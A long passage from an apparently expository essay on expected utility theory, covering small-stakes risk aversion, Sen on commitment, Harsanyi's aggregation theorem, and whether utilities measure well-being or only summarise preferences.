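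Abandoning expected utility does not solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, derive similarly absurd results for a wide range of rival theories. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a still more general argument, based on the fact that a person's wealth is already uncertain before they are offered a bet, because of their investments, their health and so on. Suppose this background risk has a standard deviation of $200 and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme results are more common than on the normal one. Someone who accepts an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 is then at least as likely to end up with any given sum or more as if they had declined. Anybody who prefers more money to less, and who takes the background risk into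 account, should therefore accept.

Larger bets need more background risk, but not an implausible amount. For an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, a standard deviation of about $10,000 is enough. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in a stock market index fund has an annual standard deviation of about $15,000. Yet they cite a survey of an American bank's clients, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical version of this bet.

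These clients were probably considering the bet by itself, which economists call *narrow bracketing* or narrow framing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) models an agent who does this. The agent always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 but accepts an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $80,050. An expected utility maximiser who cared about total wealth and refused the first bet at every wealth level would have to refuse the second too, however large the possible gain.

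So a person who cares about final wealth can't justify habitually refusing small favourable bets as ordinary caution. They would have to accept most of them, refuse some extremely favourable large ones, or admit that they care about something besides final wealth. They still wouldn't have to maximise profit. An agent who refuses the $60,000 bet because of its logarithmic utility avoids this problem, since it would take nearly every small favourable bet. If we divide the stakes by 100, so that it could gain $600 or lose $500, it would value the bet at about $48.50, close to the average gain of $50.

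### Does competition force firms to pursue profit?

Companies mostly try to make money. The simplest explanation is that their owners want them to, which doesn't assume that rationality requires it. Hammond observes that shareholders who spread their money over many firms will want each one to maximise its expected market value. One firm's bad year matters little to them, so they don't need it to be cautious. But if shareholders disagree about the probabilities, no single policy will satisfy them all. A university has less clear-cut aims, such as educating students and doing good research, and has to balance them within a limited budget.

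Another explanation is that firms with other goals go out of business. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets would favour profitable firms even if every manager chose at random, because the firms that happened to make money would survive and the rest would close. The survivors need only have made some profit, not the maximum. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms whose behaviour is far from profit-maximising will lose resources to those closer to it, whatever their managers have in mind, so economists can predict what firms do by treating them as profit maximisers. Biologists reason similarly when they treat survival as the objective of genes, which, as Hammond notes, are unaware of it.

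The goal such a process favours is less obvious. Suppose an agent with $100,000 repeatedly takes the earlier bet, scaled to its current wealth so that heads adds 60 per cent and tails removes 50 per cent. Its average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. After 100 rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails, it has $1.43 left. The average over all possible sequences is about $13 million, because a few very lucky ones end in enormous fortunes.

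An agent that values every dollar equally should accept this bet each time, and will almost certainly be ruined, whereas an agent with logarithmic utility should refuse it. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that such differences in attitude to risk can decide who survives in a market. In their model, investors repeatedly divide their wealth among risky assets. If all of them save the same share of their wealth, those who have accurate beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of wealth end up owning nearly everything. Other investors with equally accurate beliefs and equally consistent preferences can see their share of the wealth shrink to almost nothing because they have a different attitude to risk.

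Blume and Easley reached a different result in 2006, for markets in which people can insure against every contingency and choose how much to save. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. Patient investors drive out impatient ones, and among equally patient investors, those with more accurate beliefs drive out the others. These results may fail when people can't insure against everything, and investors with mistaken beliefs may then survive.

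Competition therefore puts pressure on goals, but the strength and direction of that pressure depend on the market. It also applies only to agents who need to stay in business. If the life-saver needs the drug company to survive so that it can save lives next year, it makes sense to earn a profit now as a means to that end. If selling the company and spending everything on vaccines would save more lives, the life-saver should sell. That choice would be consistent with the life-saver's goal even if the new owners cared only about money.

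### Pleasure and preference

The founders of expected utility theory did not think that every rational agent pursues happiness. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) proposed that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about the things they want, "which may be our own or other people's pleasure, or anything else whatever". He distinguished this theory from the psychology of the utilitarians, in which pleasure had a dominating position, and he used "good" to mean only what a given person desires, with no ethical sense. He offered the theory as a useful approximation to how people behave, comparing it to Newton's mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it to be false.

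Researchers have since used experiments to study the difference between wanting something and enjoying it. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. Economists had mostly ignored experienced utility because they thought that nobody could measure it, and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want pleasure would choose whatever gives them the most of it.

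Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the gap with a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake. In one experiment, patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and afterwards rated the total pain. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, but their length was almost uncorrelated with the ratings (0.03). The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last moments had a much stronger correlation with the ratings (0.67).

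This pattern can make a longer ordeal seem better in retrospect. Suppose a patient's pain is 4, then 8, then 7 in three successive minutes. The average of the worst and the last is 7.5. If the doctor adds a fourth minute with a pain of 3, that average falls to 5.5, though the sum of the pain rises from 19 to 22. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after they had finished with a randomly chosen half of the patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what had gone before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. Kahneman and colleagues also report that when people choose which of several experiences to repeat, they generally choose the one they remember as best, even if it exposes them to more discomfort.

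These people could all have consistent preferences. The amnesiac presumably prefers toast without a shock, but he is mistaken about which toaster will shock him. An agent with false beliefs can still follow the expected utility rule perfectly, so even someone who wants only pleasure may follow it and get less pleasure than they could have had.

According to Kahneman and colleagues, experienced utility also has a natural zero, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. At this point an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as water can feel neither hot nor cold. They think people's reports are similar enough to allow some comparisons between people, and they propose adding up experienced utility over time, with each moment counting equally. This is close to what Bentham wanted to measure, but they decline to endorse his view that pleasure and pain govern everything people do.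 They write that whether experienced utility is the right standard for a given outcome is a separate value judgement.

### Self-interest by definition

We can define everyone with consistent preferences as an egoist without learning anything about them. We say that people prefer what they choose, represent their preferences with numbers called utilities, and take utility to mean personal welfare. By definition, everyone with consistent preferences then maximises their own welfare, including a woman who gives away her savings or a soldier who dies to protect his friends.

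The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this reasoning in *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977). He began with what Edgeworth in 1881 called the first principle of economics, that self-interest alone moves every agent. That principle would be false if anyone acted against their own interests for somebody else's sake, whereas what Sen calls "definitional egoism" excludes only inconsistency. An economist who moves from the first to the second may appear to have defended a bold claim about human nature, but has only given consistency the name "egoism".

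Sen thought that this also hides a difference between two kinds of concern for others. In passages quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), he imagines learning that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*, which Sen wrote "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Sympathy is compatible with a broad kind of self-interest, because helping the victims also makes you feel better. A drug that made you forget about them would serve that interest just as well, but it wouldn't help stop the torture, which is the aim of your commitment.

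An agent's preferences can include commitments. Someone committed to ending torture may prefer a world without it, even if it leaves them worse off. Such preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and experiments have found people who are perfectly consistent in how they give money to strangers. So consistency does not require selfishness. Sen's separate objection was to treating a person's utility function as a measure of their welfare, which the theorem gives us no reason to do.

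In *Rational Fools*, Sen wrote that the main issue was the assumption that people pursue self-interest in each act, and that this issue does not depend on how "rational" is defined. He also saw some merit in the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to give each person two rankings, one for their ethical preferences and another for their subjective ones. If a person finds a consistent way to choose when the two conflict, a single utility function can represent their choices. But we cannot tell from that function whether they gave to a charity because they enjoy giving or because they thought they ought to.

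Sen later made a stronger claim, which this reply does not fully answer. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he argues that people can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even if those goals include the good of others. According to *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2023), this is among his most controversial ideas, because it implies that commitment makes no sense within rational choice theory, however broadly we interpret the theory.

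An executor might have to pay a dead man's money to a society that studies ghosts. She thinks the society is worthless, would rather the money went to a hospital, and could divert it without anyone finding out. She pays the society anyway, because it was his money and his decision. A defender of expected utility can say that she prefers funding the society and keeping her word to funding the hospital and breaking it. If her other choices are consistent with this preference, she will have a utility function.

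Whether this answers Sen depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, the executor prefers to pay the society by definition, and saying so explains her conduct no better than definitional egoism would. If preferences are judgements about which outcome is better, whether she prefers to pay the society is a question of fact. She may think it better, all things considered, that she keep her word, in which case she is pursuing a goal of her own. But she may think that the hospital would have been the better outcome, even with the broken promise, and that it was not up to her to bring it about. Her preferences could then be entirely consistent, and she would have knowingly chosen the option with the lower expected utility.

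## Must the agent save as many lives as possible?

Someone who wants only to save lives, and prefers saving more to saving fewer, must save as many as possible if they know exactly what each action will do. When they are uncertain, the axioms don't require them to choose the action with the highest *expected number*, or average number, of lives saved.

Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients who will die without treatment, and can use only one of two treatments. Treatment A is certain to save 400 of them. Treatment B has an even chance of saving all 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. If the doctor's utility is the number of lives saved, B has an expected utility of 500 and A has 400, so the doctor should choose B. If utility is the square root of that number, A has an expected utility of √400 = 20 and B has ½ × √1,000 ≈ 15.8, so the doctor should choose A, and should still choose it if it saved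 only 260 people. If utility is the square of the number, the doctor should choose B even if A saved 700.

All three doctors prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, and all satisfy the axioms. They differ only in their attitude to risk. But the usual reason for being cautious with money doesn't apply to lives. An extra thousand dollars helps a rich person less than a poor one, whereas the thousandth patient has as much to lose by dying as the first.

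A doctor with square-root utility must also decide which lives to count. If she counts everyone she has ever saved, and has already saved 100,000 people, she values treatment B as much as saving about 499 more for certain, so she should now choose B. It seems odd that these patients' treatment should depend on how many people she saved years ago. She could count only the lives at stake in the present decision, but then she may choose differently when she considers two decisions together than when she considers them separately. These problems count against the view that her caution is morally sensible, but they don't make her preferences inconsistent.

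### Arguments for counting every life equally

In *Expected Utility Maximization* (2024), Carlsmith and Balasubramanian defended gambles that will probably save nobody but save more people on average. In their example, a donor can pay for one patient's treatment, which is certain to work, or for an old medicine for 1,000 people, which has a 1 per cent chance of working against a new strain of their disease. The medicine saves ten people in expectation. They don't rely on the argument that such gambles save more people in the long run. If the medicine is useless against this strain, a donor could buy it repeatedly and never save anyone.

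One of their arguments breaks a long shot into a series of moderate bets. You would probably give up saving one person for certain for a 50 per cent chance of saving five, and give up saving five for certain for a 50 per cent chance of saving fifteen. Taking both bets in turn gives you a 25 per cent chance of saving fifteen, so you should prefer that to saving one for certain. Adding more bets like these, with more lives at stake, eventually gets you to a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand.

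The doctor with square-root utility would accept only the first bet. Saving five lives on heads is worth ½ × √5 ≈ 1.12 to her, which is more than the 1 she gets from saving one life for certain. She would refuse the second bet because saving fifteen on heads is worth 1.94, while saving five for certain is worth 2.24. She will stake lives on a coin flip only if she could save more than four times as many. So the argument works against people who accept moderate bets and refuse long ones, but it gives her no reason to accept the moderate bets.

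Another argument starts from the idea that it doesn't matter which random event saves a person. A thousand people are stranded on an island, and a pirate will rescue them all if someone draws ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. One of them, Bob, would be no worse off if ball 2 saved him instead, because each ball is equally likely to be drawn. We can move other people to other balls in the same way, until each ball saves ten people. Ten people are then certain to live, which is better than rescuing one person for certain. If none of the moves made the situation better or worse, the original gamble was also better than rescuing one person for certain.

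The square-root doctor must count even the first move as an improvement, although it leaves everybody's chance of rescue at 1 per cent. To her, the original gamble is worth 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.316, and after Bob moves to ball 2 it is worth 0.01 × (√999 + 1) ≈ 0.326. Her preference is hard to defend if she cares about lives only for the sake of the people living them. But she might also want some of the thousand to survive for another reason, such as that they are the last speakers of a language. Someone who dislikes inequality might instead think the moves make things worse, since they replace a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate with one in which ten people live and 990 die.

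Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also ask what the people at risk would want. If treatment A saves 400 of the 1,000 patients at random, each patient has a 40 per cent chance of surviving with A and a 50 per cent chance with B, so all of them would ask for B. A doctor who chooses A lowers every patient's chance of living so that she can be sure of saving somebody.

The appeal to unanimity depends on nobody knowing whom A would save. If A works only for people with a certain blood type, and the patients know their blood types, 400 will want A and 600 will want B. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian accept that the appeal then fails. They reply that giving everybody an equal chance can't be morally worse than giving all the chances to some arbitrary person, so if the gamble is better than saving a random person, it is also better than saving an identified one. The reply is plausible, but it assumes that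 everyone's interests count equally, which is a moral principle and not a condition of consistency.

The case is harder if blood type decides whom A would save but nobody has had a test. Everyone then wants B, but only because they don't know their blood type, and the doctor knows that a test would turn 400 of them against B. It isn't obvious that she should defer to their unanimous preference. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes several objections to deferring. Some come from people who value equality for its own sake, and another is that individuals have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact.

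Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suspect that many people choose the certain rescue because they can't grasp how much a thousand lives matter. But they also note that claims such as "saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one" go beyond the formal theory, which is neutral about values.

### From possible futures to other people

Phil Goetz's argument in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* would make the theory much less neutral. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Goetz tried to derive it, or something close to it, from the expected utility rule:

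1. A rational agent ranks lotteries by their average utility.
2. It therefore doesn't mind how unevenly utility is spread over its possible futures. An even chance of 10 or 0 is as good as 5 for certain.
3. Combining the utilities of possible futures is the same kind of ethical decision as combining the utilities of different people.
4. So a rational agent should rank distributions of utility among people by the average as well, however unequal they are.

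He concluded that his readers should either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as the maximisation of expected utility.

The third step is the weakest. As one commenter replied, the independence axiom is much less plausible when we replace lotteries with groups of people. It then requires that if you prefer one group to another, you still prefer it after adding the same extra people to both. Suppose you want the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person to be small. You prefer a pair of people with utilities of 10 and 10 to a pair with 4 and 6. If we add a third person with a utility of 4 to each pair, the gaps become 6 and 2, and your preference reverses. A second commenter thought that applying the axiom to people amounted to assuming the controversial part of the conclusion.

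An agent has good reason to treat the two cases differently. Only one of its possible futures will happen, so nobody in one future is worse off than anybody in another. But people who live at the same time can be better or worse off than each other, and an agent may care about these differences.

Goetz also conflates an agent's utility for a whole outcome with the welfare of each person in it. In one example, Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home and never remember who received the last balloon. You have one balloon to give away each day, and Veronica enjoys balloons slightly more than Betty does. Goetz thought that an expected utility maximiser would have to give Veronica the balloon every day.

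But the agent's utility function may apply to longer periods. Suppose a balloon gives Veronica 1.1 units of enjoyment and Betty 1. Over ten days, giving every balloon to Veronica produces 11 units for her and none for Betty, while giving them five each produces 5.5 and 5. If the agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two women's totals, the first plan has a utility of about 3.3 and the second about 4.6. This agent shares the balloons because it cares about equality, and it can still rank lotteries over ten-day plans by their expected utility.

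The economist John Harsanyi had made a more careful argument of this sort in 1953. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), he thought that one option is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it given an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes and other traits. Each person's life is then one of the observer's possible futures, so the expected utility rule applies directly. *Original position arguments* describes the result as the principle of average utility. Harsanyi's argument needs the moral premise that we should judge outcomes from this observer's position, but it doesn't need Goetz's analogy. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but argued that they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off person.

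### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that does without the observer. It has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. Social preferences also satisfy them.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

"Social preferences" need not belong to a government. They can be one person's view of what is best for everyone. If the three premises hold, the utility function for the social preferences is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

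U(society) = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights. With only these premises, some weights may be zero or negative. They must all be positive if we strengthen the third premise so that society prefers one lottery to another whenever it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Economists call this the *ex ante Pareto* principle. "Ex ante" means that it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

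Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we give each a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. We also set society's utility at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to know society's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

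Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Gamble 2 | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. They are both indifferent, so society must be too. Since society ranks gambles by expected utility, and two coconuts are worth 0,

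½ U(apple, strawberry) = ½ U(apple, coconut) + ½ U(coconut, strawberry).

So the value of the two fruits together is the sum of their values when only one person gets something better than a coconut.

Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in either case, he is indifferent too, and so is society. The apple is therefore worth 0.6*a*, where *a* is the value society assigns to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. In the same way, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.8*b*, where *b* is the value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. Society's utility for the apple and the strawberry is therefore 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. If society treats the two bananas as equally important, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and the total is 0.7. If it gives Ann's banana 0.7 and Bob's 0.3, the total is 0.66.

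The weights come from the social preferences, and the premises don't require them to be equal. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Harsanyi's own proof assumed, without stating it, that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. The theorem still holds without this assumption, but the proof is less intuitive and more than one set of weights may fit.

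The same reasoning applies to the pirate's urn as to Ann and Bob's two gambles. Moving Bob from one ball to another changes who lives or dies together but doesn't change each person's chances. Suppose each of the doctor's 1,000 patients cares only about their own survival, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. If the doctor's preferences satisfy the theorem's premises and she gives every patient the same positive weight, her utility must rise in proportion to the number of survivors, so she should choose treatment B. The doctor with square-root utility satisfies the axioms but violates the third premise, because she sometimes prefers one lottery to another when all her patients regard the two as equally good.

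The third premise is also less attractive when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann is almost sure it will rain tomorrow, Bob is almost sure it won't, and they want to bet their winter food supplies on it. Each expects to gain, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the bet is better than no bet. But everybody can see that one of them will starve. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), the Pareto principle can consistently be applied both before and after the uncertainty resolves if there are known probabilities, but generally not if there aren't. Harsanyi's theorems don't extend to such cases for essentially the same reason.

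### Do the utilities measure well-being?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences between lotteries, not amounts of enjoyment, though readers often take the theorem to prove utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post for a popular audience, imagines a group choosing a restaurant. Each person scores every restaurant by how much they would enjoy it, perhaps 10 for a favourite and −5 for one they hate, and the group goes to the one with the highest total. The post presents the theorem as proof that adding up these enjoyment scores is the only reasonable way for a group to decide.

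Amartya Sen made this objection in the 1970s. He accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but complained that there was "no independent concept of individual utilities", so Harsanyi had not shown that social welfare was the sum of independently defined utilities. Suppose we can measure Ann's and Bob's well-being, and each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Society can either give each of them 5 units of well-being or give Ann 15 and Bob none. Utilitarians prefer the second outcome, because its total well-being is 15 instead of 10. But the sum of utilities is about 4.5 for the first outcome and 3.9 for the second, so a society that satisfies Harsanyi's premises and weights Ann's and Bob's utilities equally prefers the first.

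Gustafsson and Kowalczyk classify such a society's view as *prioritarian*, not utilitarian, meaning that it gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. They agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs the further premise that utility rises in proportion to well-being. But they point out that the theorem still links risk and inequality, which seem separate. If 5 units for certain would be better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or 0, society should also prefer giving two people 5 units each to giving one 10 and the other 0. If the gamble would be just as good for her, society should be indifferent between the two distributions. So a person who accepts Harsanyi's premises and equal weights can't be neutral about risks to each person's well-being and also give priority to the worse off.

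Weymark added a mathematical point, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish from Sen's in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. The axioms concern only how people rank lotteries, and expected utility is just one convenient way to put numbers on a ranking. We could instead give each lottery the number 2 to the power of its expected utility. Every person would still rank lotteries in the same order, and so would society, but society would maximise the product of people's numbers (with equal weights) instead of their sum. The addition in Harsanyi's formula therefore depends partly on which numbers we choose to represent the preferences.

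Harsanyi was not persuaded. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he argued that we are utilitarians if we choose policies by adding up people's utilities and let those utilities stand for people's interests, and that refusing to call the utilities "welfare" would be a "camouflage operation". This answer to Sen fails if well-being has a scale of its own, because someone who adds up square roots of well-being then disagrees with a utilitarian about Ann and Bob. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have doubted that any such scale existed, since nobody had said how to measure it. Sen thought that introspection was enough. In an imaginary conversation he wrote about the dispute, a character says that his welfare numbers "reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps".

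John Broome filled the gap with a principle he called Bernoulli's hypothesis, according to which one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives them at least as much expected well-being. This makes utility proportional to well-being, apart from the choice of zero, so the theorem leads to a weighted form of utilitarianism. But it also implies that betting all your well-being on a coin flip, double or nothing, is never worse for you than keeping what you have. Broome found this implausible at first sight. He suggested that our ordinary idea of well-being may not determine how large the differences in well-being between outcomes are, in which case we can use the hypothesis to define them.

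Greaves similarly argues that words such as "well-being" were indeterminate when the early utilitarians used them, in the way that "size" is. If one box fits through a door and another doesn't, we know which is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to height, the area of a side or volume. For example, someone with a chronic illness might think two years with it as good as one year in full health, which suggests that a year with the illness is worth half a healthy year. Yet they might refuse any cure with more than a 10 per cent risk of immediate death, which suggests that it is worth nine-tenths of one. If the ordinary meaning of "well-being" doesn't determine which method is right, Harsanyi was entitled to choose one, which undermines Sen's complaint that he had changed the subject.

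This reply is strongest if no independent measure exists. Kahneman and colleagues thought they could measure how good or bad an experience is without asking about gambles. If well-being consists of such experiences, Sen's question has an answer that we could in principle discover, and it may not favour Harsanyi. Redefining "well-being" can't settle a moral disagreement either. Someone who wants to help the worst off first will still want to, and will only have to describe the view in different words.

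Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting with a classical utilitarian, who ranks risk-free outcomes by the sum of well-being, measured without reference to gambles. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies the axioms and the Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is then the sum of a term for Ann and a term for Bob. Moving a unit of well-being from Ann to Bob leaves total well-being unchanged, so the utilitarian is indifferent to the move. It must therefore take as much from Ann's term as it adds to Bob's, whatever their starting levels, which is possible only if each unit of well-being always adds the same amount. So well-being must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and anybody else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of it.

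The result depends mainly on the assumption that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended in this way. A prioritarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by the sum of the square roots of well-being could make the same assumption about their own ranking, and would conclude that the square roots are the utilities. They can't both be right about the same people, because only one of these scales can match a given person's attitude to risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin present their result as an answer to Sen's criticism, not as a foundation for utilitarianism.

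To get from consistent preferences to utilitarianism, we have to add at least three moral claims. The first is the ex ante Pareto principle, which makes the ranking of lotteries depend only on how good they are for each individual. The second is impartiality, which we have to add because a father who gives his own children a hundred times the weight of other people can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. The third is that utility is proportional to well-being, which separates utilitarians from prioritarians. If patients care only about whether they live or die, adding the first two claims is enough to imply that the agent should maximise the expected number of lives saved.

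## Is the rule advice or a description?

The word "must" can express a duty or a logical conclusion. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein concludes that anyone who consistently tries to steer the future in one direction "must be an expected utility maximizer", in the sense that a figure with three straight sides must be a triangle. Soon afterwards Fallenstein infers that "you should have a utility function", which sounds more like advice. The LessWrong commenter who thought that people with consistent preferences are *already* maximising expected utility was treating the rule as a description. But if these people already follow the rule, it is unclear who could use it as advice.

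### Whom could the rule advise?

Suppose a consultant tells the drug company's directors to maximise their expected utility. The profit seeker already ranks every gamble by expected utility and only has to act on that ranking. The circular director, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, has no utility function to maximise. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, call such a norm "prescriptively useless". It doesn't apply to people who break the axioms, and everyone else satisfies it by definition.

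The philosopher James Dreier defended a view of utility that leads to this dilemma. In *Rational preference* (1996), he asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is a theory of practical rationality. On his view, which Johanna Thoma's survey chapter *Decision Theory* calls constructivism, utilities are only a convenient way to write down preferences. The real advice therefore has to be about the preferences themselves, which should satisfy the axioms.

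This advice does apply to the circular director, but it leaves a lot open. The director could reverse any one of the three preferences:

- If Z no longer beats X, the order is X, Y, Z, which is also the profit seeker's order.
- If X no longer beats Y, the order is Y, Z, X.
- If Y no longer beats Z, the order is Z, X, Y.

Each repair restores transitivity and puts a different outcome first, and the axioms don't favour any repair over the others. Dreier had reason to welcome this, because he was attracted to the view, associated with David Hume, that reason can guide how we pursue our ends but not which ends we have. He thought decision theory must play a large part in any such account.

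If preferences are judgements, "already" is still slightly too strong, because weak-willed people don't always act on their preferences. We can sensibly advise a dieter to skip dessert without mentioning utility.

### A summary of preferences or a strength of desire?

Dreier's argument works only if utilities merely summarise preferences. On another reading, they measure how strongly an agent wants each outcome. These desires then help to cause the agent's preferences, and an agent can have them and still choose badly. Wedgwood notes in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that José Luis Bermúdez calls the two readings "operational" and "substantive", while Lara Buchak calls them "formalism" and "psychological realism".

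The readings differ on the cautious profit seeker, who wouldn't give up Y, a profit of $0.3 million, for less than a 60 per cent chance of X, a profit of $1 million. Suppose this director wants every dollar equally strongly but dislikes gambling. If the strength of the desire is 1 for X and 0 for Z, it is 0.3 for Y. A coin flip between X and Z then has an expected strength of 0.5, but the director prefers Y. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of 0.6 for Y. The director is therefore consistent on either reading, but follows the rule only if utility is a summary of preferences rather than strength of desire.

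Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme example. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His behaviour might fit the preferences of a consistent puritan, so the axioms alone give no reason to call it irrational. But if utility measures how much Jones really wants something, he has plainly broken the rule.

On this second reading, the rule can also help the circular director. If the director wants X most strongly, Y less and Z least, the preference for Z over X is the mistake, and the director can keep the other two preferences. Thoma points out that an agent can have utilities in this sense even if its preferences violate the axioms. But the advice is useful only to people who can tell by introspection how strongly they want things.

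Neither reading tells anyone what to want, but if utility is strength of desire, the rule restricts how people may pursue what they want. Suppose treatment A is certain to save 400 people and treatment B saves 500 on average. A doctor whose desire to save each patient is equally strong must choose B. She can choose A only if her desire to save each additional person weakens as the number saved grows. The axioms allow her to be cautious in either case, so requiring her to maximise her average strength of desire needs a separate argument.

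Thoma's chapter summarises an argument for maximising expected utility that Richard Pettigrew gave in 2014. If utility includes everything an agent cares about, it seems reasonable for the agent to be guided by its best estimate of how much utility an act will produce. According to a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that best estimate is the expected value.

For example, suppose you give a coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. An act has a utility of 2 on heads and 0 on tails, but you estimate its utility at 0.6 instead of 1. The error in each number is its squared distance from the truth. On heads the errors are 0.25 and 1.96, a total of 2.21. On tails they are 0.25 and 0.36, a total of 0.61. You would have been closer to the truth either way with 0.34 for heads and 0.68 for the act, which give totals of about 2.18 and 0.58. Here 0.68 is the average utility that a probability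 of 0.34 implies. When an estimate matches the probability in this way, no other pair of numbers has a lower total error on both heads and tails.

A cautious person could accept all this and still not want to be guided by the best estimate alone. Someone whose best estimate of the drive to the airport is 40 minutes usually allows longer. One could reply from Pettigrew's premise that the traveller cares much more about missing the flight than about waiting at the gate, and that the utilities should include this. They should also include a dislike of gambling, if the agent really cares about it. But once we put all of a person's caution into the utilities, the utilities start to look like a summary of preferences again.

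Meacham and Weisberg make a similar complaint about attempts to show that people really do maximise expected utility. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could still count them as maximisers by saying that they get a special thrill from the grocery bargain. But Meacham and Weisberg write that if we always allow such explanations, utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

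Philosophers still disagree about whether utilities are psychologically real or only summarise preferences. Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that we should use the first reading to describe how people choose, but need the second to say how they ought to choose. Philosophers also disagree about what preferences are. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret preferences behaviourally, as many economists do. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of the economists' approach fail. The two disputes are partly independent, because someone could hold that preferences are judgements and that utilities only summarise them.

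### Would another rule fit the same choices?

The same preferences can come from different rules, so even if strengths of desire are real, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't reveal them or show that consistent agents average them.

Ines and Otto each have $100,000 and can take the earlier coin bet, which would leave each of them with $160,000 on heads or $50,000 on tails. Ines averages the logarithms of the two fortunes, so she refuses the bet, like the earlier agent with logarithmic utility.

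Otto doesn't use logarithms or take averages. He raises each fortune to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

160,000^½ × 50,000^½ ≈ 89,443.

This is the *geometric mean* of the two fortunes. It is less than $100,000, so he refuses too. If the chance of heads rises to 3/4, Otto gets about $119,628 and Ines gets the logarithm of the same sum, so both accept. They will agree about every bet in which they can't lose everything, because

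w₁^p₁ × w₂^p₂ × … = e^(p₁ log w₁ + p₂ log w₂ + …),

where the w's are the possible fortunes and the p's are their probabilities. The exponent on the right is Ines's average, and Otto's number rises whenever it does.

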